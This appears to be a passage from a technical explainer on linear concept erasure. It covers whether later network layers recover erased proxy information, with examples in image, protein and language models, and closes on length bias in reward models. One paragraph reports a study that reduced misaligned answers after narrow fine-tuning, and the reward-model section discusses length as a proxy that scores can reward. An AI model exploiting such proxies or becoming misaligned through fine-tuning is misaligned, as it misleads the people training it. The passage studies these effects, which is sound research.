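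An edit to a representation can change how a model uses the information in it without removing any of that information. Suppose an edit replaces the representation R with AR, where A is an invertible matrix, and a later layer computes w·R. If the layer stays frozen, its output becomes w·AR, which may be very different. If the layer is retrained, it can learn the weights (A⁻¹)ᵀw and recover the original output exactly.

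*When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) tests an edit that shrinks some directions without deleting them. Across three language models and seven properties, new linear probes averaged 0.893 balanced accuracy both before and after the edit. The frozen model could still behave differently after such an edit, so a probe's accuracy alone does not show what text the model would generate.

Retraining is a confounded test because it may teach the model to use the proxy when the edited model did not. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, saw a related effect after editing weights instead of representations. They trained two-layer networks to detect logical clauses and then made them forget one. Fine-tuning only on the other clauses brought the forgotten one back in 83% of runs with one unlearning method, 46% with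 another and none with a third. When the clause returned, the weights had mostly moved back towards their original values. If a proxy returns after retraining, it was therefore easy to restore, but the edited model may not have been using it.

### Whether later layers use what linear erasure leaves

Linear erasure leaves differences in variance and in other nonlinear features, and an ordinary network layer can convert these into differences in the mean. In the earlier brightness example, the two groups differ only in variance. Many networks apply the function ReLU(x), which is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Two such units can compute

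ReLU(R) + ReLU(−R) = |R|,

which averages 0.80 on grass and 1.60 on snow. A linear predictor in the next layer can then use the background again.

Fel and colleagues observed this kind of recovery in DINOv2, a pretrained image network. They applied LEACE at the ninth block while training the whole network on their version of Waterbirds. A new linear probe at that block detected the background with an AUROC of 0.59, but a nonlinear probe exceeded 0.98. The background groups had equal means but differently oriented covariances. Within two more blocks, linear probes could detect the background again. Worst-group accuracy was also lower with LEACE than with the sensitivity penalties, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of the covariances.

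Evidence that a model can use the remaining information comes from a toy network with one ReLU block before the linear eraser and another after it. The best possible accuracy was 81% with the proxy and 65% without it. The eraser was refitted at least every ten training steps. A linear probe then found almost no trace of the proxy, but the network still reached 80% accuracy immediately after a new erasure. It had learned to represent the proxy multiplied by an intended feature, and this product has no covariance with the proxy.

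Replacing the later block with a linear layer reduced accuracy to 50%, although a nonlinear probe could still recover the proxy. Whether the model could use this kind of leftover information therefore depended on its later layers. The experiment used a single random seed, and ordinary networks may not learn such a code so readily.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar recovery in AION-1. They used LEACE to remove all linear information about spatial extent from the first block's outputs, averaged over all parts of the input. After the next block's attention step, a linear probe could recover extent almost as well as in the unedited model (R² of 0.909 against 0.912). But because they erased the information only from the average, later layers may have used differences between the parts instead of differences in covariance.

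A more direct test would match the group means, then match the covariances too, and check whether the second step changes the output. There is little evidence of this kind from language and protein models. One result appears in a reader's comment on a post by d_model, a group that trains AI agents to do interpretability research. The reader had edited ESM-2, a language model for protein sequences, to remove the differences between its average representations of two structural shapes, helices and strands. A further edit, based on a version of LEACE that also matches covariances, reduced the likelihood of the correct amino acids by 2%. This suggests that ESM-2 uses the covariances, but the reader reported no random control, so general damage to the model could also explain such a small change.

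### Where linear removal changed behaviour

Linear removal often changes what a model does, even if nonlinear information remains. Fel and colleagues found that, with DINOv2 frozen, LEACE, INLP and a simple projection all raised worst-group accuracy to around 95%, about as much as the sensitivity penalties did. This held even when the layers trained on top were nonlinear and could in principle have used the remaining information. The training data had no exceptions to the correlation between proxy and label, so balancing weights could not have helped.

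The result was similar on chest X-rays in which every patient with a collapsed lung also had a chest drain. Ordinary training reached 33.3% worst-group accuracy, and training on balanced data reached 56.0%. Linear erasure closed most of this gap. The test set had only 25 patients in each group, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by 4 points.

Linear removal also partly worked in AION-1. Extent became recoverable again in later layers, but erasing it still lowered the R² of a redshift probe at the end of the network by 0.054, compared with 0.011 for a control eraser fitted to shuffled labels. The information that later layers recovered therefore did not fully replace what the eraser had removed.

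In 2025, Casademunt and colleagues applied the same idea to language models that learn harmful behaviour from fine-tuning on a narrow task. Their method, concept ablation fine-tuning, projects out the directions for unwanted concepts during fine-tuning. They reported ten times fewer misaligned answers, with no loss of performance on the fine-tuning task. This result measures behaviour, so it is better evidence about what the model does than a low probe score would be. In Fel and colleagues' toy network, the nonlinear code developed more slowly than a new linear one, so a short fine-tuning run might end before a nonlinear code forms.

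### Response length in a reward model

A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers use the scores to train the language model. Because people often prefer longer answers, length can become a proxy for quality. In 2024, Lichang Chen and colleagues tried to prevent this with ODIN, a reward model that computes two scores from a shared representation. Training pushes one score to correlate with length and the other not to, and developers use only the second to train the language model. This method almost eliminated the second score's correlation with length.

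That result alone does not settle whether length still influences the score. Suppose answers with 100 extra words are on average one point better, because they contain more useful information. A score that measured only quality would then be correlated with length. If the score is quality minus a multiple of length, zero covariance requires

multiple = Cov(quality, length)/Var(length) = 0.01 points per word.

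Adding 100 words of padding to an answer would therefore lower its score by one point, even if the padding did not affect the answer's quality. Scoring the same answer with and without padding would reveal this influence, but the correlation between score and length would not, because it would be exactly zero.
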